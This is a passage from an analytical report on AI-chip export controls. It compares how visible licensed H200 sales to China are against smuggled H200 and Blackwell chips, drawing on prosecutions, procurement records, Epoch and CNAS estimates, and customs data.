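Critics of licensed sales can argue the opposite. Before 2026, an H200 in mainland China was strong evidence that someone had broken US export rules, because the US had not allowed sales of the chip there. Some H200s in China are now legal, so identifying the model is no longer enough to indicate a violation. The Wire China (2026) points out that the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, which included charges over H200s, on the same day that President Trump announced that Nvidia would be able to sell the chip to approved Chinese companies.

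The procurement notice for Northwestern Polytechnical University's purchase of two cards did not identify their source or confirm delivery. They could have come from smugglers or from a licensed buyer that resold them. A lawful sale seems unlikely because the university is on the US Entity List, which means it needs a special licence to receive American technology. A similar purchase by an ordinary company would be much harder to interpret. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) also relied on purchase records, which are less conclusive when the chip is an H200 and the buyer is not blacklisted.

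Licensed sales make smuggling harder to recognise mainly for journalists and researchers, who see a chip or an advertisement but not the paperwork. Officials who can see the confidential licences and export declarations can tell smuggled chips from licensed ones much more easily. A customs officer would also still find a shipment of H200s from Malaysia to China suspicious, because licensed chips should come from the United States.

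Licensed sales can't disguise smuggled Blackwell chips, because no Blackwell chips can legally enter China under a US licence. Epoch estimates that Blackwells made up roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025. Sellers inside China may not need to disguise smuggled chips at all, because selling restricted American chips does not break Chinese law.

None of the prosecutions described above involves a smuggler passing off H200s as licensed ones, because the alleged shipments took place before Nvidia had any H200 licences for China. Given the usual delays, a case from 2026 might not become public until 2027 or 2028. For now this is a plausible risk without a documented example, whereas there is some evidence of displacement from 2025. Legal sales could also reduce smuggling while making the remainder harder to identify.

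### Licensed and covert flows side by side

| | Licensed flow | Covert flow |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the public knows | 23 to 113 days for Nvidia's latest quarterly sales; about six months for the US approvals that Congress released | Seven months to more than two years for court cases; at least four months for Epoch's estimate |
| Width of the range | Sales: the high figure is 1.4 times the low one. Arrivals on the mainland: about six times | Epoch: 5.5 times. CNAS: about 40 times |
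| Who holds the records | Nvidia, BIS, customs authorities, the testing laboratory and the buyers | Smugglers, middlemen and buyers; investigators, Nvidia and server makers have fragments |
| Buyer | The public knows some of the approved companies, but not how many chips each received | Usually hidden unless a case or a procurement record names the buyer |
| Place | Often unclear whether a chip is on the mainland or in Hong Kong | Usually hidden after the chip leaves its declared destination |
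| Use | Companies state it when they apply, but the public cannot check it | Hidden |
| How the sources mislead | Approvals can greatly exceed sales, and revenue can include chips that have not arrived | Court cases miss most smuggling but include failed attempts; estimates share assumptions; a price quote may not lead to a sale |

Licensed sales are far easier to see than smuggling, but mainly up to the point where Nvidia records the revenue. Estimates of licensed H200s on the mainland range from 20,000 to 122,000, proportionally as wide as Epoch's range for smuggled chips. In absolute terms, smuggling is still much more uncertain, because Epoch's low and high figures differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's range is a 90% interval from a statistical model, while the range for licensed arrivals comes from three sets of assumptions with no probability attached.

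Customs data are useful for tracking licensed chips but can be misleading about smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a tool that uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone. The tool attributes 72% of the computing power since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips. If smugglers divert a server to China after it arrives in Malaysia, estimates based only on import records would overstate Malaysia's share and understate China's.

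BIS could count licensed H200s by adding up export declarations, but smuggling leaves no equivalent record. According to Oreskovic, Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that Nvidia found diversion difficult to control because it probably involved the company's "customer's customer's customer". Huang had an interest in playing down Nvidia's responsibility. But if his description is right, Nvidia's sales records would identify only the first buyer, and investigators would need records from at least two more companies to find out who received the chips.
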